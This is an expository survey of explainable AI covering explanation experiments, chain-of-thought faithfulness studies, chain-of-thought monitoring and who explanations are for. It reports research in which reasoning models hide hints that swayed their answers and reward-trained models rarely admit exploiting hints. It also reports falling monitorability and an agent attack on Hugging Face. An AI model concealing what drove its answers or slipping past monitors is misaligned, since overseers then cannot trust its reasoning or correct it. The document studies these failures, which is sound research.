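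Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, used an online experiment to test how different ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which selects and orders the posts that users see, affected participants' beliefs and judgements. All the explanations made people more aware of how the system worked, and helped them determine whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less effective at helping people evaluate whether the output was correct or judge how sensible and consistent the system's behaviour was.

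This fits Clancey's experience with MYCIN. You can know that a feed favours posts from close friends without knowing whether it should, just as you can know the tetracycline rule without knowing whether it is right. However, the study measured people's own beliefs and judgements, so it does not show that they would catch an actual bias.

Comparing these findings with those of Lim and colleagues by matching labels is also risky. According to reading notes on jzhao.xyz, the News Feed paper treats "how" explanations as descriptions of a system's reasoning and data sources, and "why" explanations as justifications that give the motivations behind the system without disclosing how it works. In the table of seven readings, this kind of "why" is a question about the designer's aim. Lim and colleagues used "why" for questions about what had led to a particular output, so a result about one kind is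 weak evidence about the other.

In a 2019 experiment, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues tested disclosure of the inner workings more directly. They asked 199 online participants to use different interfaces to understand an algorithm for university admissions. The interfaces differed in whether they showed the algorithm's inner workings and whether they let people change an applicant's details and see the effect on the decision. Both features improved comprehension. Changing the details helped more but took longer.

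People can learn a good deal about a model by asking it what-if questions, without seeing any of its steps. For the refused applicant, a web page where she could enter a different income and see the new score might be more useful than the formula. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, neither the type of interface nor how well people understood the algorithm affected their trust, whereas in the 2009 study why-explanations had increased both understanding and trust. A bank therefore can't count on any of these explanations to make customers trust its decisions.

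## Language models: stated reasons and actual computation

People designed the explanations in these experiments, but a language model can write an explanation of its own answer. If a loan officer asks one whether to approve an application, it may give reasons after its recommendation. It may also write out its reasoning first, called a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains of thought before they answer.

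The order matters because a language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, but an explanation written afterwards cannot. Neither necessarily describes how the model reached its answer. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns a model that it can be unfaithful by including something that does not represent its true reasoning or by leaving out something that was causally important.

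Suppose a model would normally recommend approving a loan applicant, but the officer mentions that the branch manager would refuse the application. The model then recommends refusal and cites the applicant's missed payments. Those payments may justify the refusal, but citing them is not a faithful how-explanation because it omits the remark that changed the recommendation. Wick's expert systems needed a second program to construct such an account, but a language model can produce one without being asked to.

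### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found when they used attribution graphs to study how Claude adds 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates another for a sum near 92.
- The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates another for a sum ending in 5.

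Claude reached 95 by combining an estimate near 92 with a final digit of 5. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own methods for doing arithmetic without writing down the steps.

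The researchers also tested the last-digit feature by changing it. The feature was active when the model predicted the year for volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, where the year is 36 + 1959 = 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year became 1998, as expected. This is good evidence for the last-digit path, despite the limits of attribution graphs. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* also describes a model that adds by solving smaller problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, the model separately calculates the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers.

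A pupil who wants to know why 36 + 59 is 95 should get the carrying method, because she can check each step and use it for other sums. An engineer who wants to predict Claude's mistakes needs the account traced from its computation. If the model estimated the sum as 101 instead of 92 and then chose the nearest number ending in 5, it would answer 105. An engineer who believed Claude's own description, that it carries the 1, would wrongly expect errors such as 85, which comes from forgetting to carry.

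*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it reflects the model's internal process. It recommends techniques such as circuit tracing for developers and simple explanations in lay terms for end users. This division works for the engineer and the pupil. But a user who asks Claude how it added two numbers may be deciding whether to trust it with larger ones, and a simple but unfaithful answer doesn't help with that decision.

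Chains of thought can be unfaithful too. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step that matched the one it wrote, taking the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

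According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Researchers therefore usually test long chains of thought without examining the circuits. They introduce something that influences the model's answer and check whether the text mentions it.

### Planting a hint

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tests models on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. One question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly picks Mississippian. The researchers then add to the prompt that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam. If the model switches to Hohokam, the professor's opinion probably caused the switch.

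A second model checks whether the chain of thought discloses this influence. To count as disclosure, the text must suggest that the first model would have chosen differently without the professor's opinion, for instance by stating that Mississippian seems the best fit but the professor deserves respect. A chain of thought that only repeats the professor's opinion, or simply claims that the Hohokam built temple mounds, does not count.

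Chua and Evans compared reasoning models from three families with ordinary language models, which also wrote out their reasoning. The table shows how often each model disclosed a hint that had changed its answer.

| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black square marking an answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
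| Long argument for an answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek's ordinary model disclosed the professor's opinion only 7% of the time, so reasoning models were clearly better at disclosure. But when a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model's disclosure rate was near zero. Models also switched answers for no apparent reason in 1% to 5% of cases, so some of the hints they didn't disclose may have had no effect.

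### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download 498 questions with six types of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Young measured disclosure in two ways. In the stricter one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, certain keywords counted as disclosure, and three other models judged any text without them.

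| Model | Keywords and three judges | Claude's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
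| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Young says that the models' relative rankings are stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by Claude's judgement and first by the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks third and ninth. The two methods also rank the types of hint differently. When the hint is an expert's opinion, the disclosure rate is 53.9% by Claude's judgement, the second lowest of the five types Claude judged, but 97.3% by the other method, the highest. A model can easily mention the expert without admitting that it followed the expert's opinion.

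The same model's disclosure rate can also vary widely between studies. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study but 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used the same six types of hint. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, a less demanding judge and possible updates to the model. A disclosure rate therefore means little unless readers know how the hints were worded and what counted as disclosure.

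Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, tested a situation closer to ordinary use. Models received information about the user's preferences before answering questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees. The information came either from the user's message or from a tool, such as a program that retrieves emails. It was either an explicit summary of the preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it.

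They counted disclosure only if the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They then calculated

share of answers that follow the preference without disclosure = F × (1 − D)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and D is the share of those whose chain of thought discloses the decision. If a model follows the preference in half of all cases and discloses this in 60% of them, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or one answer in five.

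All 15 open-weight models disclosed the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The drop ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Asking models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed this gap for only seven of the 15, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. All 15 also disclosed the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

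Each question had only two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position when it wasn't given the information. A second judge gave every model a higher disclosure rate but confirmed the main findings.

An officer at the bank who tells a model what he wants may therefore see his influence in its reasoning. He is less likely to see it if the model finds his complaints about late payers in old emails, so he may not realise that the complaints affected its answer.

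### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

These results support the view that a chain of thought is not an explanation just because it looks like one. It may omit an influence or include a calculation that never took place, and a reader usually can't tell this from the text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez and colleagues, makes this point.

An omission disqualifies a chain of thought only if the recipient needs the missing information. For example, an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know about the manager's remark, even if everything else in the model's reasoning is true.

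How much the written reasoning influences the answer also varies. In experiments that Young summarises, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer depended heavily on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise inserts errors to test whether they affect what the model writes next, and links the reasoning's causal role to the task's difficulty. If a model would give the same answer without its written steps, those steps at best describe reasoning that happened elsewhere in the model.

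Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring reply that the text only has to be informative enough to reveal misconduct, even if it is incomplete. On a task that requires long reasoning, a model may be unable to do all the work in a single pass through its network, so it has to write down intermediate results to use later. A harmful plan that needs many steps would then probably leave signs in the text. The hint experiments are a poor test of this argument because copying an answer from a hint takes almost no reasoning.

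Even so, they provide some support for it. Claude judged that the models in Young's study disclosed hints presented as stolen answers in 79.4% of cases, compared with 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. Young also reports that Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The same text can therefore be fairly good at revealing rule-breaking but nearly useless for finding out what else affected an answer.

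Chen and colleagues found that when training encouraged models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases. A suspicious statement in a model's reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one does not show that the model behaved well.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that monitoring depends on five conditions:

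1. The model produces a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning.
2. People can read it.
3. It matches the computation the model performed.
4. The monitor detects harmful behaviour expressed in it.
5. It helps the monitor more than the model's actions alone would.

The third condition again requires faithfulness, although a monitor can tolerate gaps unrelated to harm. The fifth most directly tests whether the text is informative enough. Gema and colleagues asked two monitoring models to detect when an answer had adopted a user's preference. Access to the chain of thought helped the weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, wherever the preference came from. It detectably helped the stronger one, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference was in the user's message.

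In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running. This is the company's own judgement of a hypothetical, but the attack involved long sequences of actions, where the defenders' reply is strongest.

Newer models may weaken the first condition. In September, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman also quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". A monitor can learn less from a model's written reasoning as the model becomes able to do more without it.

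### Readable reasoning and useful reasoning

A chain of thought that helps a model solve a problem may be unpleasant to read. DeepSeek's developers trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct answers to mathematical and coding problems, without judging the reasoning. The resulting text expresses uncertainty, backtracks from mistakes and tries different strategies. Developers of ordinary chat models have often used a second model, called a reward model, to score the whole response, including any reasoning, according to human preferences.

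Chua and Evans tested whether such scoring could favour unfaithful text. They asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses in which the professor's opinion had changed the answer. One response in each pair disclosed this and the other didn't. Its scores strongly favoured the unfaithful responses for every model and hint tested. In the temple-mound example, the response that deferred to the professor got 0 and the one that invented a fact about the Hohokam got 9.

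They suggest that a reward model may treat an honest mention of the hint as an irrelevant invention, because it has no information that the answer changed. They also suggest that people may prefer a simple argument to one full of doubts and corrections. GPT-4o stood in for both the developers' reward models and human readers here, so the result is only indirect evidence of what people prefer. It does show how rewarding text for its appearance could make the text less truthful.

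The length of a model's reasoning is not a reliable guide to its faithfulness either. In Young's study, OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest reasoning, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and disclosed hints in 56.9% of cases, as judged by Claude. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a median of 951 tokens and disclosed them in 84.9%. Shorter reasoning can therefore be both easier to read and more faithful, but a developer would have to measure readability and faithfulness separately. Davies and Bearman propose one score for how easily a person can follow the reasoning and another for how well it matches what the model did.

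If training penalises particular content in the chain of thought, a model may learn to leave that content out without changing its behaviour. So a developer who wants text that suits ordinary readers has good reason to leave the original chain of thought as it is and produce a separate version for them.

### Summaries for users, full text for monitors

Commercial developers often show users only a summary of the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman give two legitimate reasons for withholding the full text. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. OpenAI says it monitors everything Astra and similar models do when used internally, including their full chains of thought. It has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools.

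A summary can leave out important information beyond what the full text already omits. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers. The full text discloses the hint's influence in 70 of those cases, and the summaries keep 30 of those disclosures. A monitor who reads the full text can learn about the hint in 70 cases, while a user who reads only the summaries can learn about it in 30. If the summaries' author, human or machine, kept what most users would want to read, a user who needed to know about the hint would have difficulty noticing that it was left out.

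Final answers usually reveal even less than chains of thought. Using a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the difference as systematic suppression, but it may have a more ordinary cause, since the prompt told models to choose exactly one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer misses most of what the chain of thought discloses.

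Outsiders also need the full text of a model's chains of thought to check what developers report about monitoring. Davies and Bearman checked disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for five measures, one for each of their conditions. At least one company had reported each measure, but none had reported all five. Most of the results came from the companies' private tests, which nobody else can reproduce without the original chains of thought. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving qualified third parties access to the full text and to relevant details of the model's architecture, without publishing either.

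## Who the explanation is for

Some researchers group all recipients of explanations by their role, such as using or monitoring a language model. Others group them by what they know or what they want to find out. The choice matters because a doctor and a patient, for example, can have the same role in a decision and still need different explanations.

### Six roles in a loan decision

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles people can have in relation to a machine learning system. The table applies them to the invented bank.

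| Role | At the bank | What they may want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Analysts who built the formula, and the bank as its owner | Where the formula predicts badly |
| Operator | Clerk who enters the application | Whether she has entered the right data |
| Executor | Managers who set the pass mark | Whether following the score leads to good loans |
| Decision subject | Applicant | Why the bank refused her, and how to change or challenge that |
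| Data subject | Earlier borrowers whose records the bank used for training | How their data affect other people |
| Examiner | Financial regulator or ombudsman | Whether the bank followed the rules |

An executor makes the decision that the system informs. Tomsett and colleagues give this role to a lender's senior staff because they set the rules, while the employee who deals with customers only passes on the decision. If an applicant asks why the pass mark is 70, that employee may not know.

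Data subjects are easy to overlook because they never see the system's outputs and may not know that it uses their records. Suppose an earlier borrower wants the bank to delete her record because she doesn't like it being used to judge strangers. If the bank fitted a formula to past loans, deleting her record won't affect its decisions until it refits the formula. Deletion could change the next decision if the bank instead uses a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the results of similar past loans. She needs to know which model the bank uses before she makes the request, and she can't learn this from an explanation of a particular applicant's score.

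The same person can have several roles. A clerk who applies for a loan at her own branch is both an operator and a decision subject, and she could use what the bank taught her as an operator to improve her chances of getting the loan.

### When doctor and patient both decide

Medical advice is harder to fit into the scheme. In one of Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios, a doctor enters a patient's data and the system suggests treatments, which the doctor and patient then discuss. The doctor is the operator and the patient is the decision subject, but Tomsett and colleagues debated who the executor is. The doctor decides which treatments to offer and would have to answer to a medical authority for that choice, but the patient decides whether to accept one. If the patient is a child, the executor may be a parent.

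Suppose the system recommends a drug that extends terminally ill patients' lives by two months on average but causes severe nausea. The doctor may want to know which test results led to the recommendation and whether the training data included similar patients. The patient may care more about whether nausea affected the recommendation. If the system ranks treatments only by survival, an accurate explanation of the test results would leave out the fact that nausea played no part in the ranking.

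If the hospital calls both the doctor and the patient executors, the label doesn't distinguish between the information each of them needs. Calling only the doctor an executor is worse, because the hospital might then explain the recommendation to the patient as if it were already settled.

### What people know and what they need

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, use the example of doctors and patients to argue against classifying people by role in general. They object that a role mixes up what people know with what they need. For instance, the role of creator ties a need for debugging tools to an understanding of machine learning, but an auditor who understands much less of it may want the same detailed view. People's needs also change as they get used to a system, even if their role stays the same.

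They propose describing knowledge and needs separately. Formal knowledge consists of theories that people learn through long study. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply them, usually with tools, and comes from practice. Personal knowledge comes from experience and includes a person's values. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider setting, which Suresh and colleagues call the milieu. For the loan, the nine combinations might look like this:

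| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | How least squares sets the weights | How to run the modelling software | Which settings caused trouble last time |
| Lending | Theory of credit risk | How to read a credit file | Remembering that one paid both bills on time |
| Wider setting | Research on discrimination in lending | Familiarity with other automated services | Living in an area that banks avoid |

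The personal column is the most useful addition. If a clerk has entered two missed payments by mistake, the applicant may be the only person who knows. She can find an error that the bank's analysts would miss, but a scheme based on roles would leave debugging to the analysts. Suresh and colleagues found that researchers rarely considered personal knowledge of machine learning itself. Of the 58 papers they reviewed, 23 described people with instrumental knowledge of it, 15 with formal knowledge and two with personal knowledge.

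They divide needs into three levels. The long-term goals are to understand the model and to trust it. The next level has seven objectives: improving the model, checking that it complies with standards, deciding how to act on an output, justifying an action, learning how the model uses one's data, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. The lowest level consists of tasks, such as assessing whether a particular prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. Evidence that a score is unreliable could help a manager decide whether to overrule it and help the applicant contest the refusal.

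Suresh and colleagues also consider an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it mentions skewed training data but not the social causes of the skew, such as redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A campaigner against discrimination may well need that history, but an applicant deciding whether to reapply may not, so this requirement fits poorly with the researchers' own view that needs vary.

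Nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives give 63 combinations, not counting people who have several of each. A bank cannot test every applicant's knowledge of credit risk, but it knows who has applied for a loan. Roles are therefore a practical way to decide who should get an explanation and what they may see, but knowledge and objectives are better guides to what the explanation should contain.

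### Starting from interests or questions

Another approach starts from what people want. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer and colleagues use "desiderata" to mean people's interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands regarding a system, and treat satisfying them as a main aim of explainability. According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), they sort people into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. This list has no separate category for the earlier borrowers whose records trained the model, but it does separate the organisation that deploys a system from the people who use it, which helps when a bank's interests differ from those of its staff.

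People may not know which technique to ask for. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) describes several ways around this, including giving designers a list of questions that people might want an explanation to answer. Vera Liao and colleagues' question bank is one such list. A designer at the bank could give loan applicants and loan officers a list like this to choose from. An applicant who has never heard of counterfactual explanations might pick "What would I have to change?", and an officer who has never heard of error rates might pick "How often is the score wrong for people like this?"

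A person's expectations can matter as much as the question they ask. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes an experiment with a text classifier in which explanations of why the system had produced an output seemed appropriate to people only when they had expected that output. When they had expected a different one, counterfactual explanations didn't seem appropriate either. This is discouraging for lenders, because the applicants most likely to ask for an explanation are those who expected a different answer.

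### What changes from one recipient to another

Suppose the bank has to explain the refusal to the applicant, one of its analysts and an ombudsman. The formula and the file are the same for all three, but four things in the explanation may have to change.

Explanations for different recipients differ in vocabulary, detail and scope. A credit applicant can understand "you missed two payments last year", while an analyst may prefer a weight of −15 per missed payment. Preece, Harborne and colleagues warn in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that detailed accounts of a model's inner workings can overwhelm people, and that more information does not necessarily help them perform better. The applicant wants to know about her own score, but an ombudsman investigating a discrimination complaint has to compare many applicants.

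The fourth is disclosure. Preece and colleagues consider explanation by example especially suitable for users, because subject experts have traditionally favoured it. But if the bank showed the refused applicant the most similar earlier borrowers, it might reveal their incomes and debts. Tomsett and colleagues therefore suggest withholding such examples from people in some roles. The bank could instead describe an invented borrower with typical figures, as long as it told the applicant that the borrower was not real.

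Preece and colleagues divide the people interested in explanations into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. They suggest that developers and theorists mostly ask whether the system is built correctly, which requires looking inside it, while users and ethicists mostly ask whether it is the right system to build, which post-hoc explanations are often enough to answer. They admit that this division risks overgeneralising. Like Zednik's assignment of questions to people, it fits auditors poorly, since they may also need to look inside a model.

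They also raise the possibility of a single layered explanation instead of a separate one for each group. The bank's letter could begin with the two missed payments, continue with the comparison it used and end with the formula. An applicant who was an accountant could then read further than the bank expected. Layers don't solve the disclosure problem, though, because the bank would still have to remove anything she was not allowed to see.

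### When the provider has something to gain

The discussion so far has assumed that the provider wants to give recipients what they need. In 2022, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues examined what happens when the provider's interests conflict with the recipient's. Several explanations of the same decision may be defensible, the provider chooses among them, and the person the decision is about cannot check that choice.

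A wide range of explanations is defensible, partly because techniques measure different things. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple example of chaos. Because they knew the equations, they could work out from the physics what different kinds of explanation ought to show. They concluded that families of methods address distinct questions and do not approximate one true explanation. They also noted that a mathematically valid method may be only partly relevant to a particular group of people.

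The loan formula shows how a provider could exploit this. An applicant with one missed payment, which is the average, gets an attribution of zero for that feature. A sensitivity measure, which measures how the output responds to a small change in a feature, gives −15 points per payment. A bank could report the zero to avoid questions about how harshly it treats missed payments, or the −15 to blame the customer. Both numbers are correct, and the applicant can't calculate the one she wasn't given because she has neither the formula nor the other applicants' records.

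### Whether openness invites gaming

A lender may also have a good reason for secrecy. Tomsett and colleagues note that applicants could game a system they understand well. The refused applicant needs 20 more points. If she knows that each year at an address is worth two points, she could give her parents' address, where she has been registered for fifteen years, and reach exactly 70 without being any more likely to repay the loan.

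If she learned that each missed payment lowered her score by 15 points and paid her bills on time for a year, she would also pass. The bank would have little reason to object, since it wants borrowers who pay on time. The danger therefore comes from features that people can change without changing what the bank is trying to measure. The bank could reduce that danger by checking addresses, or by dropping such an easily faked feature, and still disclose how it treats missed payments.

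Even if the bank hides the formula, answering what-if questions may reveal it. Suppose the bank has a web page that shows the score for any figures the applicant enters. Her own figures give 50. Adding €1,000 of income gives 60, removing one missed payment gives 65 and adding one year at her address gives 52. From these four scores she can work out all three weights and the constant. If the page showed only "approved" or "refused", she would need many more attempts, but she would also learn less about how close she was to approval.

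### What an independent check requires

An examiner can investigate a decision in ways the decision subject cannot, but only with enough access to the system. Tomsett and colleagues say that a system has to store its decisions and explanations, or be able to regenerate the same explanations later. An examiner may also want to enter new data to see how sensitive the decision was, which requires the system to respond as it would have when it made the decision. They warn that this could require a lot of resources for models that keep updating themselves.

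Even the fixed loan formula can cause trouble here. Suppose an ombudsman reviews the refusal two years later, when the average applicant has two missed payments instead of one. If he repeats the attribution with the new average, missed payments get −15 × (2 − 2) = 0, although they were the top reason in the bank's letter. He might wrongly accuse the bank of inventing a reason. To check the letter, he needs four things from the day of the decision:

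- the version of the model that the bank used
- the applicant's record as it was then
- the explanation method and its settings, including the reference group
- the ability to run the model on other cases.

With this access, he can also try the explanations that the bank chose not to give. He could discover a pattern that no single letter would reveal. For instance, the bank might compare applicants with the average when this makes their own conduct look to blame for the decision, and with approved applicants otherwise.

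Tomsett and colleagues observe that a system's owner will ultimately decide how transparent it is to each role, and they suggest that owners use the six roles to plan access. Letting the bank control access is reasonable for protecting other borrowers' data, but it creates a conflict of interest when applied to examiners, because the bank would decide how thoroughly they may investigate it. An outside authority has to set the examiner's access if the check is to be independent.

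### The same explanation, different readers

If recipients need different explanations, people with different backgrounds should respond differently to the same one. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed testing this by giving one explanation to two groups, such as the engineers of self-driving cars and the people who ride in them. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues ran such an experiment with 96 students on a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. All participants were 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

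Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made the same moves but commented on them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language. The second only announced each move, for example "I will move right". The third displayed its numerical estimates of how good each possible move was, but nobody told the participants what the numbers meant or which move each one belonged to.

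Participants then ranked the robots on how understandable their explanations were, how intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Across both groups, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as high for the robot that gave reasons as for the one that announced its moves. They were 2.66 times as high for the robot that announced its moves as for the robot with numbers.

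Background affected how people ranked the two less popular robots. The online workers had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher (odds ratio 1.99), while the students had about twice the workers' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher (2.15). The students considered the robot with numbers more intelligent but less understandable than the one that announced its moves.

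This result shows that a technical background can change people's impressions, but not that the students understood more. The numbers had no labels, so they were nearly useless to anyone, and Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in them. The most popular explanations were also the furthest from the robots' actual method. A separate language program had written them to sound like a person thinking aloud, while the numbers determined the moves. The two groups also differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one was made up of students on a single course and the other of paid online workers.

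In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) measured performance instead of impressions. They asked 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose chest X-rays with the help of written advice. For half of each doctor's cases, arrows on the image marked the area the advice was based on. Some doctors were told the advice came from an AI system, and the rest were told it came from a radiologist.

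| | Internal and emergency doctors | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy with arrows | 5.66 points (p = 0.042) | 3.41 points (p = 0.120) |
| Gain in rated quality of advice, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.24 (p = 0.011) | 0.11 (p = 0.195) |

The figures do not establish that arrows help non-specialists but not specialists, because a result can be significant in one group and non-significant in the other even when the effects are the same. The gains in accuracy differ by about 2.3 points, and a rough calculation from the p-values gives that difference a standard error of about 3.5. Gaube and colleagues' statistical model did not include a test of whether the effect of arrows depended on expertise. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and they seemed to benefit from arrows on the hardest case.

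The experiment has two other limits. The advice was always correct, so a doctor's answer counted as accurate if she agreed with it. The arrows may have improved the doctors' diagnoses or only made them more willing to agree. Also, a senior radiologist wrote the advice and drew the arrows, including those that participants attributed to an AI system. The results therefore apply to arrows that point to the right place on an image, which a real saliency map may fail to do.

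*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) reports earlier findings that gender and education also affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust them, but considers the evidence limited. In any case, a preference is a weak reason to give someone a different explanation, as the popularity of the talking robot shows.

### Explanations that language models tailor

Writing a separate explanation for every kind of reader used to take a lot of work, but a language model can do it in seconds. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that rewrites the same feature attributions for patients, clinicians and data scientists. The attributions come from two models that predict diabetes and stroke.

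XstrAI first puts the prediction, the patient's data and the attributions into a fixed record. One language model then plans the explanation for a particular reader, a second writes it, and a third checks it against the record and can return it up to twice. In one stroke case, the checker rejected a version for the patient because it listed hypertension and gender as reasons for a positive prediction, when both had pushed the prediction the other way.

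The table compares XstrAI's texts with those from a simpler method, which gives one language model the same record and an instruction to write for patients. The last two columns show how well another language model could recover information from the text, where 1 is perfect.

| Text | Average words | US school grade needed | Patient's data | Direction of each feature's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
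| XstrAI for data scientists | 232 | 15.7 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| XstrAI for clinicians | 151 | 17.1 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| XstrAI for patients | 162 | 12.1 | 0.000 | 0.698 |
| Simple instruction, for patients | 162 | 12.8 | 0.782 | 0.992 |

XstrAI omits figures such as a blood sugar reading from the patient's version by design, which explains the zero. The lower score for direction is more worrying, because it means the text often got wrong or left unclear whether a feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk. With the simple instruction, the text kept nearly all of this information at the same length and almost the same difficulty. Both versions still require about twelve years of schooling, which is a lot for a text meant for the general public.

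XstrAI also changes the order of the reasons. In the patient's version, features that a person can change, such as body mass index, move up by 0.62 places on average, and others, such as age, move down by 0.31. This may be useful to a patient who wants to act, but she could easily conclude that her weight mattered more to the model than it did. The attribution also doesn't show that losing weight would reduce her risk of a stroke, or even that it would lower the model's prediction by a particular amount.

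Most of the evidence that the tailoring works comes from language models standing in for readers. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1) matched every XstrAI text to its intended audience in 208 cases. When they ranked XstrAI's texts against those from other systems, XstrAI came first for patients and clinicians but third for data scientists, behind two versions of the simple instruction. For clinicians, a text written for no particular audience came second, and the models agreed poorly with one another (0.34 for diabetes and 0.45 for stroke, on a scale where 0.80 is the usual minimum for reliability). Musicco and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable clinical styles, but it could equally mean that language models are poor judges of what clinicians want.

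Only 15 people took part in the human test, five for each audience, and the "patients" were lay people reading about someone else's data. Each person read six texts and rated them from 1 to 5. On average, the lay readers gave 4.2 to the statement that they understood the factors behind the prediction, compared with 4.7 for clinicians and 3.9 for data scientists. The average trust ratings were 3.0 for lay readers, 4.1 for clinicians and 3.3 for data scientists. Nobody read an untailored text for comparison, so these ratings can't show that tailoring improved anything, including satisfaction.

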